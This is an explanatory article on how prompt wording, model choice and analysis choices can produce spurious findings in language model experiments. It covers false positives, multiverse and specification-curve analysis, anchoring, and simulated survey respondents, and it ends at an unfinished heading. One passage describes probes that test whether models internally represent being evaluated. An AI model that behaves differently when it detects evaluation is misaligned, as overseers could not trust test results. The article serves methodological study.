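# Prompt choice as a researcher degree of freedom in language model experiments

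## How the choice of a prompt can produce a finding

A language model is a program that generates text in reply to text. Researchers increasingly run experiments on these models much as psychologists run them on people. They ask a model a question many times, vary one detail, count the answers and draw a conclusion about how the model behaves. Often they conclude that the model has a disposition, meaning a tendency of its own, such as a political leaning, a personality trait or resistance to shutdown.

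A language model's answers depend on the prompt, which is all the text it receives before it answers: the instructions, the question, the answer options and any system message (a standing instruction that a developer or experimenter places before the user's message). Researchers can put the same question in many different prompts, and the answers can differ between them. Methodologists call a choice a researcher degree of freedom when the researcher could defensibly have chosen differently and the result might then have changed.

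The idea comes from psychology, where researchers found in the 2010s that many published results did not hold up. A result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if data at least as extreme would occur less than one time in twenty when there is no real effect. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated a set of psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, compared with 36% of the repetitions (Vaccaro, 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*).

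### From question to published claim

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether language models defer to people who claim expertise. In the control condition, a user states a doubtful medical claim and asks the model about it. In the expert condition, the user first mentions being a doctor. The researcher then compares the share of replies that endorse the claim in each condition. If the share is higher in the expert condition, the researcher reports that language models defer to claimed expertise.

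Wording is the most obvious choice. A prompt can convey expertise with "I am a doctor" or "I have practised medicine for twenty years", and it can ask "Is this true?" or "Do you agree?". Much smaller details can also change the result. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, describes a study in which GPT models seemed to hold human-like preferences in moral dilemmas. When Oh and Demberg relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed. The judgements also changed when the instruction to reply in one word was rephrased as a question.

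The researcher may leave the system message empty, use a stock line about being a helpful assistant, or ask for medical accuracy. The answer format can be a forced yes or no, a rating scale with or without a midpoint, or free text. A forced choice rules out hedged answers, which may well be the most common kind in free text. The researcher also chooses the models, their versions and the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are.

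Some replies will decline to judge the claim and recommend seeing a physician. Suppose each condition produces 100 replies. In the expert condition, 48 endorse the claim, 22 reject it and 30 decline, while in the control condition 52 endorse, 38 reject and 10 decline. A researcher who drops the refusals finds 69% endorsement in the expert condition and 58% in the control, and concludes that the model defers to doctors by 11 percentage points. A researcher who counts refusals as failures to endorse finds 48% and 52%, which reverses the direction of the effect. Both rules are easy to defend. Researchers have the same latitude in scoring, since they can sort free-text replies with a keyword rule, a human reader or a second language model (with a prompt of its own).

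An experiment with four possible wordings, three system messages, three answer formats, four models, three rules for handling refusals and two for scoring already has 864 possible versions. Each complete combination of choices is a specification. The paper reports only one or a few specifications, though its title refers to language models in general.

### Why nobody needs to cheat

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed how much this kind of flexibility increases the rate of false positives, which are significant results where no effect exists. They attributed the problem to ambiguity about which decision is best and researchers' desire for a significant result. In roughly 30 articles from one journal, they found that some researchers discarded reaction times below 100 milliseconds as too fast, while others used cut-offs of 150 or 200. Each cut-off is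 defensible, so a researcher can choose whichever one gives a significant result.

Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 samples with no effect in them and analysed each as a flexible researcher might. Choosing between two outcome measures or their average raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. The freedom to drop one of three conditions, on its own, raised it to 12.6%. The rate reached 60.7% when the researcher could do both of these and could also collect extra observations after seeing the result and control for gender.

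They also ran a real experiment that produced an impossible result. Students who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates, than students who heard another song (p = 0.040). In the short report, they described 20 students, two songs and a statistical control for father's age. In the full report, they disclosed 34 students, a third song, a dozen questions and a check of the results after every ten or so participants. Without the control for father's age, the difference was far from significant (p = 0.33). Leaving out the third song closely resembles trying a prompt in a language model experiment and not reporting it.

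Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that the problem can arise even when the researcher runs a single analysis. Let y be the data, φ the analytic choices and T the test. If a researcher fixes φ in advance and computes T(y; φ), the 5% error rate holds. A researcher who fishes computes the test under many values of φ and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken thought most researchers instead compute one test, T(y; φ(y)), in which the choices depend on the data, so different data would have led to a different and equally reasonable test. A p-value depends on all the data that might have occurred, so it matters what the researcher would have done with them.

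In the expertise experiment, the researcher might read fifty free-text replies, see that most are hedged, and switch to a forced yes or no because hedged replies are hard to score. If the free text had shown a clear effect, the researcher would have kept it because it is closer to how people use these models. Both reasons are sound, but the choice of format depends on the replies. The researcher runs only one full experiment and can truthfully deny having run several and picked the best result.

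Researchers might also search deliberately for a prompt that produces the result they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a hypothetical researcher who finds no effect with the first prompt, then rewords the instructions, changes the output structure, adjusts the temperature and reruns the experiment until one configuration reaches significance. Kosch and Feger (2025) coined the name PARKing (Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes) for this in *Prompt-Hacking*, an opinion paper about using language models to analyse data. Gelman and Loken came to regret similar names, "fishing" and "p-hacking", because researchers who know that they did not try many analyses conclude that the problem does not apply to them.

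### The arithmetic of picking a prompt

Suppose first that a claim of expertise has no effect under any prompt, and that the researcher tests it under 20 prompts with fresh replies each time. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that all 20 find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A researcher who would report only an effect in the predicted direction still has a 40% chance of getting one. This calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the researcher scores the same replies by 20 different rules, the tests overlap and the chance is lower.

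Collecting more replies does not reduce the 64% chance of at least one false finding, but it makes the false findings tiny. With 10,000 replies per condition and endorsement near 50%, the standard error of the difference (its typical chance error) is √(2 × 0.25 / 10,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. The largest of 20 spurious differences is then about 1.3 points, which is too small to matter to a sensible reader.

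This protection disappears once the effect itself varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose the effect averages zero over all reasonable prompts but is normally distributed across them with a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a researcher who tries 20 prompts and keeps the best can expect an effect of about 9 points. With a standard error of 0.7, that is some 13 standard errors from zero, and it would remain significant after any correction for having run 20 tests.

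Under these assumptions, extra replies make the wrong conclusion look better supported:

| Replies per condition | Standard error (points) | Chance that a single prompt, chosen blindly, gives a significant effect | Expected largest of 20 measured effects (points) | The same, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 | 11% | 16.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 42% | 10.2 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 78% | 9.4 | 13.3 |

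The third column involves no selection among prompts. A researcher who writes and tests only one prompt, with 10,000 replies per condition, will report an effect about four times in five, even though the average effect across prompts is zero. The difference is real under that prompt, and anyone who reruns the experiment with the same prompt will find it again, but it is a mistake to conclude that the model shows the effect in general.

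Gelman and Loken remarked that multiplicity would do little harm where true effects and samples are large and measurements are precise and vary little. Researchers can easily collect large samples of replies from language models, but collecting more replies does not reduce the variation between prompts.

A scatter of 5 points in an effect is plausible but not established. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded a classification prompt while preserving its meaning. Swapping in synonyms moved the result by about 3 points, too little to distinguish from chance, while restructuring the clauses moved it by 8 to 28 points relative to other phrasings. However, these are shifts in a level, whereas an effect is a difference between two conditions, which does not change if a rewording shifts both equally.

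Helm and Priebe (2026) provide more direct evidence in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*. They gave models the roles of shoppers with various demographic profiles and asked whether each would buy the product that a customer's message described. To create a comparison with no true difference, they split 50 paraphrases of one message about wanting sneakers into two halves. In some configurations, standard paired tests at the 5% level found a significant preference between the halves more than 80% of the time. This false positive rate rose with the number of profiles, paraphrases and repeated replies. The tests assume that the simulated shoppers respond independently, but a given paraphrase tends to shift all their responses in the same direction.

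Psycholinguists have known about this mistake since Clark described it in 1973. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) uses its usual name, the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A researcher treats the particular words or sentences in a study as if they were the only ones of interest, then generalises to language at large. Researchers can avoid this by sampling wordings as they sample people, and treating them as a sample in the analysis. In the example above, 10,000 replies per condition to one prompt estimate the average effect over prompts with an error of about 5 points. Spreading the same budget over 20 prompts, with 500 replies per condition for each, reduces the error to 1.3 points. Helm and Priebe found the same pattern in their data. Their test built around paraphrases detected real differences better, for nearly every model, with 20 paraphrases and 5 replies to each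 than with 5 paraphrases and 20 replies to each.

The wording of a prompt can determine the direction of a finding as well as its magnitude. Several groups have tried to detect from a model's internal activations whether it represents being under evaluation. They compare activations on prompts that announce a test with those on prompts that resemble ordinary use, and compute a score from the difference. Two published studies disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with model size. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six framings of each kind, crossed them into 36 pairs, kept the task text identical and scored four models from the Qwen2.5 family. The correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, a range that includes both published correlations. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

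A correlation across four models is fragile, but the trend under a given pair of framings was similar on separate halves of the test items, so sampling noise does not explain the spread. Two other model families also produced both positive and negative trends. Noël then estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably the score separates one model from another. The estimate was 0.018 with one pair of framings. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.54.

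### Many options, cheap trials and no trace

Vaccaro catalogued the choices a researcher can make when experimenting on AI agents, which are language models used as participants, sometimes with tools or memory. The taxonomy's seven categories cover much more than wording.

| Category | Choices it covers |
|---|---|
| Agent selection | Model family and version, temperature and similar settings, limits on length or thinking time, fine-tuned or base model |
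| Scaffolding and environment | Memory, tools, placement of instructions in the system message or the user's message, number and roles of agents, timing and batching of requests |
| Prompt engineering | Wording, worked examples, amount of context, retrieved documents, order of instructions |
| Experimental design | Tasks, scenarios or items, number of replies per condition |
| Response processing | Rules for reading answers, treatment of refusals, criteria for a valid reply, retries |
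| Analysis | Outcome measure, averaging, statistical test, control variables, number of metrics tested, exclusions |
| Reporting | Which models, prompts and conditions appear, whether exploration passes for a planned test, whether pilot studies appear at all |

Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI agents offer both flexible design and cheap reruns, which other fields meet separately. Studies of human participants are flexible, but recruitment, payment and ethical review make every extra version expensive. Conventional machine learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed test sets and standard metrics leave less to choose. With a language model, testing another configuration takes seconds and costs pennies. A psychologist with 864 possible designs might run two of them, while a researcher with access to a model can run a good part of the list in a morning.

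Papers then tend to leave out the alternatives the researcher tried. A paper may report results from GPT-4 without mentioning that the researcher also tested Claude and Gemini, or print one prompt and omit dozens of earlier drafts. Vaccaro points out that this selection can even produce an apparent safeguard, such as consistent results across three models from different families. Those results are a real test of robustness if the researcher tested only three models, but they create what Vaccaro calls an illusion of robustness if the researcher tested more and reported only the three that agreed.

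In *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026) examined what 286 papers from three leading software engineering conferences disclosed about their use of models and prompts. About 70% printed prompts word for word, at least in part, but 16% gave the exact version of the model. Fewer than half (46.5%) mentioned refining a prompt, 44% gave results for different prompt variants, and 23% named prompting as a threat to the validity of their results. Most of these papers use models to automate programming tasks, where tuning a prompt is ordinary engineering. When a paper doesn't mention refinement, readers can't tell whether any took place.

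Publishing the code is of limited help. It lets others rerun the final specification and get the same numbers, but Vaccaro distinguishes this from credibility, which depends on whether the result reflects a robust phenomenon. Simmons and colleagues had earlier made a similar objection to open data as a remedy. They argued that a journal that lets researchers leave a condition out of the article will presumably let them leave it out of the posted files.

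### Sensitivity and selection

Prompt sensitivity, where results vary with the prompt, is easily confused with prompt selection, where a researcher reports a prompt because its result was favourable. Sensitivity is a property of the model and the measure, and anyone with access to the model can test for it. To detect selection, readers would need to know the history of the study, which is usually private.

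Most of the literature measures how sensitive results are to the prompt. A typical example is *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), a study of values in language models, which used five prompt variants for each task and computed the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a share of the mean). It was 9.3% for a values questionnaire and between 1.7% and 2.5% for tasks in which the model made or justified decisions. So some measures are fairly steady, and a researcher gains little by picking prompts for them. Such checks can also overstate sensitivity, because with a single reply per prompt, random variation between replies looks like an effect of wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) traces this confusion to studies that take one output as representative of a prompt.

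The sensitivity of a result to prompt wording roughly limits how much selecting a prompt could have added to it. If effects vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 5 points around zero, the best of 5 prompts will show an effect of about 6 points on average, the best of 20 about 9, and the best of 100 between 12 and 13. Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts, and a researcher who tried five wordings is unlikely to remember that as a search. High sensitivity doesn't show that selection took place, since the researcher may have written only one prompt and published the result.

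Detecting selection requires comparing the reported result with the results that other prompts would have given. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, did this for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and classification and often take a short instruction. They generated about 40 plausible instructions for each of 11 tasks, ran six models on all of them and checked where each model's published benchmark score fell in the resulting distribution. For most models, the published score was above the median. When one model received its best instructions and the others kept their defaults, the ranking changed, with one model rising from fifth place to third. Any of the six could take first place if it received its best instructions and its rivals received their worst. A developer can give a new model a milder version of this advantage without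 noticing, by working hard on its prompt and leaving the older models on a default.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen stress that none of this need be intentional, since a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development. Their result could also arise without any search for a better prompt, because a developer's own instruction may resemble those in the model's training data and therefore outperform an outsider's paraphrases. Some published scores were also well below what other instructions achieved, which would be unlikely if developers always reported the best-scoring instruction.

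## How multiverse and specification-curve analysis work, with anchoring as the example

A reader who sees the result from only one prompt cannot tell what other reasonable prompts would have produced. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher runs every defensible specification, or a sample of them, and reports all the results. A specification curve plots those results in order of size, with the choices behind each one marked underneath.

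Psychologists in Leuven, working with Gelman, introduced multiverse analysis in 2016. They re-examined a published claim that on the fertile days of their cycle, single women are less religious and women in relationships are more religious. To test this, a researcher has to decide which days count as fertile, how to estimate when the next period starts, whom to exclude, and whether a woman who is "dating or involved with only one partner" is single. The Leuven group listed several reasonable options for each decision, taking many of them from the original researchers' other publications. This gave 120 workable combinations for the first of two data sets. The published analysis had p = 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 combinations gave a significant result. In the second data set, 88 of 210 did, but the effect mostly disappeared when the analysts counted women dating one partner as being in a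 relationship.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) introduced the curve in *Specification curve analysis*, along with a way to test all its results together. In one example, they re-examined a finding that hurricanes with feminine names do more damage than those with masculine names. The finding did not hold up when they varied which storms they included, how they measured the variables and which regression model they fitted.

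In both examples the data stayed fixed and only the analysis varied. Changing a prompt produces new data, so a multiverse for a language model varies the experiment as well as the analysis.

### From a list of choices to a curve

*Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a step-by-step guide for several disciplines, advises researchers to begin by deciding which result to track. In the expertise experiment described earlier, this would be the difference in endorsement between users who say they are doctors and those who do not.

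The researcher then lists every choice and its options. An option is defensible if a study that used only that option could pass peer review. Researchers can collect options from published studies, consult a panel of experts, or ask independent teams to design one version each.

Short and colleagues stress that combinations need checking too, because two sound options may not fit together. Simonsohn and colleagues also exclude redundant specifications. Some of the expertise experiment's 864 versions are duplicates, because the choice between a keyword rule and a second model as scorer matters only for free-text answers. The other two formats, a forced yes or no and a number on a scale, don't require that judgement. Removing the duplicates leaves 576 specifications.

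The researcher runs these and records the effect in each. Varying the rules for refusals and scoring takes little extra work, since the researcher can reuse the same replies. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, argue that researchers should also report the combinations that fail to run, which papers usually omit. In a language model experiment, the equivalent would be a prompt that the model nearly always refuses, or answers in a form that the scoring rule cannot read. Leaving such prompts out makes a finding look more general than it is.

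To draw the curve, the researcher sorts the 576 effects from most negative to most positive and plots them from left to right. Below the curve is a grid with one row for each option, and a mark in a row means the specification above it used that option. If the marks for free text cluster on the left and those for forced choice on the right, a reader can see that the effect depends on the answer format. Researchers usually also report the median effect and the directional consistency, which is the share of specifications in which the effect has the same sign.

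A multiverse can also support the original finding. Linde and colleagues reran a study that found news outlets write more about China in countries that trade more with it. They varied the keywords, the cut-offs for including articles and outlets, the measure of distance from China, the statistical model and one of its starting assumptions. The estimated relationship between trade and coverage was positive in all 144 combinations, although in some of them the margin of error included zero.

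### Testing the whole curve

Many of the 576 results come from the same replies scored under different rules, so the results are not independent and some of their agreement is automatic. A researcher therefore cannot compare the share of significant results with the 5% expected by chance.

Simonsohn and colleagues solve this with a joint test. If claiming expertise has no effect in any specification, shuffling the labels "expert" and "control" among the replies should make no difference. The researcher shuffles the labels at random, recomputes all 576 effects and records a summary of the new curve, such as its median. Each reply keeps its shuffled label under every scoring rule, which preserves the overlap between specifications. Repeating this 1,000 times shows what curves look like when there is no effect. If the real median is 4 points and 8 of the 1,000 shuffled curves have a median at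 least that far from zero, the p-value is 0.008.

The test statistic can be the median effect, the share of specifications with a significant effect in the predicted direction, or the average z value (each effect divided by its standard error, then averaged). Observational data have no randomly assigned labels to shuffle, so researchers can instead resample the data in a way that forces the effect to zero. The guide to the specr software package on R-universe shows the observed curve plotted against the 2.5th, 50th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled curves.

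However, a significant joint test means only that the effect is nonzero in at least one specification. When effects vary between prompts, that can happen even though the average effect is zero. In the earlier example, the effect of claimed expertise averages zero across prompts, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A researcher who runs 20 such prompts with 10,000 replies per condition and applies the joint test to the median will get a significant result about 78% of the time, as often as one who tests a single prompt. Adding prompts doesn't lower this rate, because it brings the median in the real data closer to zero but narrows the spread of the shuffled medians in the same proportion.

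To test whether the effect holds on average across prompts, the researcher has to treat the prompts as the sample. An ordinary t-test on the 20 measured effects does this and keeps the false-positive rate at 5%.

### Which choice moves the result

A curve shows how much the results vary, and researchers then want to know which choice is responsible. A common measure is eta-squared, the share of the total variation that one choice accounts for:

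η² = sum of squares for the choice / total sum of squares.

To calculate the total variation, the researcher squares the distance between each specification's result and the overall mean, then adds up the squares. To calculate the variation for a single choice, the researcher first replaces each result with the mean of all the results that used the same option, then repeats the calculation.

Suppose an experiment has two wordings and two answer formats, and the model endorses a claim at these rates:

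| | Wording A | Wording B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format 1 | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Format 2 | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Mean | 30% | 40% | 35% |

The four results lie 25 and 15 points below the overall mean and 15 and 25 points above it, so the squared differences add up to 625 + 225 + 225 + 625 = 1,700. Each format mean is 20 points from the overall mean, which gives 4 × 400 = 1,600. Each wording mean is 5 points away, which gives 4 × 25 = 100. Format therefore explains 1,600/1,700 of the variation, or 94%, and wording explains 100/1,700, or 6%.

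A choice can matter even when its eta-squared is zero. If the two rates under format 2 were swapped, to 60% for wording A and 50% for wording B, both wordings would average 35% and wording would have an eta-squared of zero. Changing the wording would still move the result by 10 points under either format, but in opposite directions. The 100 missing from wording's sum of squares belongs to the interaction, the part of the variation that depends on the combination of wording and format. A report that lists only the separate choices would leave it out.

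Eta-squared also depends on which options the researcher included. Without format 2, wording would explain all the variation, although its effect would still be 10 points. An eta-squared of 6% for wording therefore does not mean that wording is harmless, and is best read alongside the shift in points.

### Anchoring in 2,430 specifications

Vaccaro applied the method to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. People who are first asked whether the Danube is longer or shorter than 1,000 kilometres typically give a lower estimate of its length than people who are first asked about 4,000. Anchoring is among the most widely replicated findings in research on human judgement, so it is a natural effect to look for in a language model.

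The usual measure of anchoring is the anchoring index, which Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed in 1995. It is the difference between the two groups' median estimates divided by the difference between the two anchors. If the anchors are 3,000 kilometres apart and the groups' medians are 2,000 and 3,200 kilometres, the index is 1,200/3,000, or 0.4. An index of 0 means the anchor has no influence, 1 means the estimates move as far as the anchors do, and a negative index means the estimates move away from the anchor. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

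Vaccaro crossed six choices:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families | 9 |
| System message | Human-like persona, incentive, none | 3 |
| Anchor distance | High, medium, low | 3 |
| Delivery of the anchor | Comparative, embedded, incidental | 3 |
| Question | Five quantities to estimate | 5 |
| Outliers | Include, exclude | 2 |

Multiplying these gives 2,430 specifications. The anchoring index ranged from negative values to more than 1.0. Depending on the specification, a researcher could report that language models anchor in reverse, not at all, as people do, or more strongly than people. Vaccaro presents this as an illustration and takes no position on whether anchoring in language models is real.

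The range exaggerates the disagreement. With 2,430 results, the two most extreme will be far apart even if most of the others agree, and some of that distance will be due to chance. The index is also noisier when the anchors are close together, because its denominator is small. A chance difference of 150 kilometres between the medians changes the index by 0.05 if the anchors are 3,000 kilometres apart, and by 0.5 if they are 300 apart. Vaccaro doesn't report a joint test or how much of the variation comes from each choice, so the demonstration shows that researchers could reach opposite conclusions, but not which choice would lead them there.

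### Choosing three models afterwards

The anchoring results could easily be used to create the illusion of robustness that Vaccaro warns about. By selecting from all 2,430 results after seeing them, someone could write a paper reporting that three models from different families consistently show human-like anchoring.

Some arithmetic shows how easy that would be. The five choices other than the model can be combined in 270 ways. If each family supplies three of the nine models, there are 27 ways to pick one model from each, which makes 7,290 possible three-model studies. If each model scores in the human range in 30% of the combinations, independently of the others, all three will do so in 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the possible studies, which is about 197. If each model also shows no anchoring in another 30% of combinations, about 197 other studies would support the opposite conclusion, with all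 three models showing no anchoring. Real models are probably not independent, since developers train them on similar text, and that would make agreement more common.

A researcher can do much the same with fewer attempts. If the direction of an effect in each model were a coin toss, three models chosen in advance would all show the predicted direction 12.5% of the time. If the researcher instead tests six models and reports only three, at least three of the six must show the predicted direction, which happens 66% of the time.

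Evidence from psychology suggests that selection is not always so powerful. Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Analyzing the Multiverse*, used data from ten large projects in which many laboratories repeated the same experiment under the same protocol. They built a multiverse for each of 294 studies, usually with thousands of analyses, by varying which participants they excluded and how they combined questionnaire items. In 205 of the studies, no analysis gave a significant result in the predicted direction. Most of the projects had found no effect overall, so these choices often could not have turned a null result into a significant one.

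In the remaining studies, the choice of analysis could change the result considerably. Estimates from different analyses of the same study typically had a standard deviation of about 0.1, where 1 is the standard deviation between participants, but in one laboratory the highest and lowest estimates were 1.27 apart. One project had tested whether people cooperate more under time pressure. Its average effect across laboratories was −0.03 when Olsson-Collentine and colleagues picked analyses at random, and 0.45 when they picked the most significant analysis in each laboratory. The spread of estimates within a study was almost unrelated to the number of participants, so larger samples did not reduce it.

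Language model experiments probably leave more room for selection than these studies did. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues could vary only decisions made after data collection, so the analyses of a study shared most of their participants and tended to agree. They caution that selection may succeed more often when the options overlap less, such as when a researcher switches outcome measures. Different prompts overlap even less, because each one produces a new set of replies.

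They also found that the most influential choice differed between laboratories that followed the same protocol. In one, the results depended mainly on how accurate participants had to be to stay in the analysis, and in another on the rule for outliers. A breakdown by eta-squared can therefore reflect chance features of one data set. Someone who finds that answer format matters most for one language model should check this on new replies and on other models before recommending a standard format.

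### Prompts that ask different questions

Including too many options can be as misleading as including too few. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, consider a researcher who treats five two-way choices as arbitrary when one option is better each time. Only one of the 32 combinations (3%) uses the best option for every choice. With three options per choice, the figure falls to 0.4%. The median result of such a multiverse mostly reflects inferior analyses, which can obscure a real effect.

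Del Giudice and Gangestad therefore want researchers to pool options only when they have reason to expect equivalent answers. They describe three ways options can fail this test. One is that some options measure the same thing less well than others. A multiverse study of teenagers' well-being and technology use included more than 15,000 measures, each built from a single questionnaire item or a small group of items. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that one full 25-item questionnaire had a reliability of about 0.80, meaning that 80% of the variation in scores was signal, while a single item from it had a reliability of about 0.14. In a language model experiment, one yes-or-no question and the average of 25 questions would differ in the same way.

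Other options estimate different effects. "Is this true?" asks the model to judge a medical claim, while "Do you agree?" also invites it to side with the user. A user's claim to be a doctor could affect the second answer more than the first, in which case the average effect would not describe either question. Options can also differ in precision, for example when one specification uses 10 replies and another uses 1,000. Where researchers cannot tell whether options are equivalent, Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend running the multiverse anyway but openly treating it as exploratory.

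By this standard, Vaccaro's 2,430 specifications are not a single multiverse. They cover 405 combinations of model, question, anchor distance and form of delivery, and whether the model anchors is a separate research question for each. For example, one model might be asked whether an answer is higher or lower than a distant anchor, while another is given a text that happens to include a nearby number. Each combination has only six versions, from three system messages and two rules for outliers. Even the system message may not be an arbitrary choice, because a model told to answer like a human may be imitating human anchoring.

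Which variations belong in the analysis depends on how broad the claim is. A researcher who concludes that language models show anchoring has generalised over models, questions and forms of delivery, and so cannot reasonably object when a critic varies them. If the conclusion concerns only one model and one kind of anchor, trying others tests a claim the researcher didn't make. Short and colleagues make a similar distinction based on the purpose of the analysis. They would include every defensible option that researchers have used when the aim is to find out why published studies disagree, but only the equivalent ones when the aim is to test whether a single effect is robust.

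### No complete list of prompts

A researcher can list the common ways of handling outliers, but not all the reasonable ways of phrasing a question. In *Language Model Hacking*, Card doubts that multiverse analysis will much help social scientists who use language models to label documents, because there is no obvious limit to the prompts they could write and running orders of magnitude more experiments may be expensive.

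Researchers do not need a complete list of prompts if they can draw a sample. Simonsohn and colleagues allow random sampling when there are too many specifications to run. Twenty prompts are enough to estimate the standard deviation of an effect across prompts to within about 16%, if the effects are roughly normally distributed. That would distinguish a finding that shifts by 1 point across prompts from one that shifts by 10. Linde and colleagues favour small multiverses restricted to the most important choices, which also require fewer runs.

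Sampling does not fully answer Card's objection, because a sample represents only the population it came from. If a researcher asks one language model for 50 paraphrases, the paraphrases will probably share that model's style, and results may vary less across them than across prompts written by different researchers. Prompts from earlier studies or from real users would support a broader conclusion. In either case, the researcher has to say where the prompts came from, because the conclusion applies only to the population they were sampled from.

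### Reading the result

It is also unclear what a reader should conclude from a multiverse analysis. Jessica Hullman, in *What a multiverse good for anyway?* (2026), a blog post about a paper written with Julia Rohrer and Gelman, distinguishes three uses. A multiverse can prompt reflection by showing that a result might have come out differently. It can persuade readers when an effect is present, or absent, however one analyses the data. It can also serve as a serious tool of inference, which Hullman considers the most troublesome use because researchers who cannot agree on one analysis have no reason to find it easier to agree on a whole set.

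Hullman warns, as do Short and colleagues, against reading the share of specifications that support a finding as the probability that the finding is true. If 80% of specifications show an effect, the other 20% may include the only sound analysis. The share depends on how many options the researcher listed that favor the effect and how many that don't.

This warning needs some qualification for prompts. When analysts fit different statistical models to one data set, at most one model matches the process that produced the data, and counting how many models agree does not help to find it. There is usually no correct prompt in that sense, since people phrase the same request in many ways. If a researcher draws prompts at random from real requests and the effect is positive in 80% of them, the 80% estimates how often the effect would be positive across such requests. Most multiverses, however,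 are grids that give every combination equal weight, so their percentages do not estimate that frequency.

Hullman expects these questions to become more pressing, because an AI agent can now find the decision points in a published paper and generate a multiverse with little effort. This would make it easy to discover that a result is fragile, but someone would still have to judge which variations were reasonable.

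### A multiverse that flatters

Choosing what to include in a multiverse is itself a researcher degree of freedom, as Linde and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an effect is positive when the model must answer yes or no and negative when it answers in free text. With two wordings for each format, directional consistency is 50%. If the researcher adds eight paraphrases to the yes-or-no version only, 10 of 12 specifications are positive and consistency rises to 83%, even though the effect still depends on answer format in the same way.

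Crossing every wording with every format would block this move. The researcher could still replace the yes-or-no format with three similar ones, such as yes or no, true or false, and A or B. Three of the four formats would then give positive results, and consistency would be 75%. A critic can do the opposite by adding weak or irrelevant prompts until they obscure the effect. Both can describe the result as a test of many specifications.

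Short and colleagues recommend preregistration, so that researchers cannot drop unfavourable specifications after seeing the results. Vaccaro suggests registering the multiverse too, including the rule for combining its results. Preregistration does not stop a researcher from registering only options whose results seem likely to agree, and with a language model, a few minutes of piloting would be enough to find them.

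Reporting results separately for each format would expose the padding in the example above, because readers would see one group of formats with a positive effect and one format with a negative effect. Publishing the result of every specification goes further by letting readers remove the choices they reject and recompute the rest. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues released their data in a form that allows this.

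## Simulated survey respondents

In the anchoring example, nobody knew which of the 2,430 results was right. Researchers who use language models in place of survey participants can check their results by asking people the same questions. They call the models' answers silicon samples, or simulated respondents.

### One model, many populations

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) made the best-known case for the method in *Out of One, Many*, using OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. They argued that a model trained on the writing of many kinds of people has many biases, and that the details in a prompt select among them. If the prompt describes a young, conservative white man, the model's answers should be distributed like those of such men. They called this property algorithmic fidelity and claimed it for groups, not individuals.

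People who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters, so Argyle and colleagues took their descriptions of people from representative surveys. Let V be a vote and B a backstory, a first-person description of one survey participant. The researcher estimates the overall vote as

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

where P(B) comes from the survey and only P(V | B) comes from the model. The estimate is then only as good as the model's idea of how people with a given backstory vote.

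In their first study, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, as real survey participants had done. Human judges thought that people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. The second study used the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. GPT-3 received up to ten facts about each participant, including party and ideology, and completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". Its answer matched the person's reported vote in 85% to 89% of cases across three elections. Much of that agreement came from people whose vote is easy to predict from their party. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans, but for independents in 2020 it was 53%, barely better than guessing.

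The third study tested whether GPT-3 reproduces the links between many attitudes. Each prompt was a mock interview containing one person's real answers to eleven of twelve questions, and GPT-3 supplied the missing answer. Argyle and colleagues measured the association between each pair of questions with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). GPT-3's values were on average 0.026 below the human ones.

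They wrote that their template for predicting votes was an unoptimised first try. They also reran the interviews at other temperatures. Results at 0.7 and 1.0 were similar, but at temperatures near zero, GPT-3 exaggerated the associations and described every respondent as white.

Their tables also show an effect of answer format that they did not discuss. GPT-3 matched real voters less well when the researchers asked about third parties. In the interview, "someone else" was an option alongside Clinton and Trump, and 52% of simulated voters chose it, compared with 8% of real ones. The vote study had counted only the two main candidates, and there GPT-3 came within 5 points of Trump's share. The split between those two was also close in the interview, where Trump got 51% of the simulated voters who chose one of them and 48% of the real ones.

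### One correlation in 252 configurations

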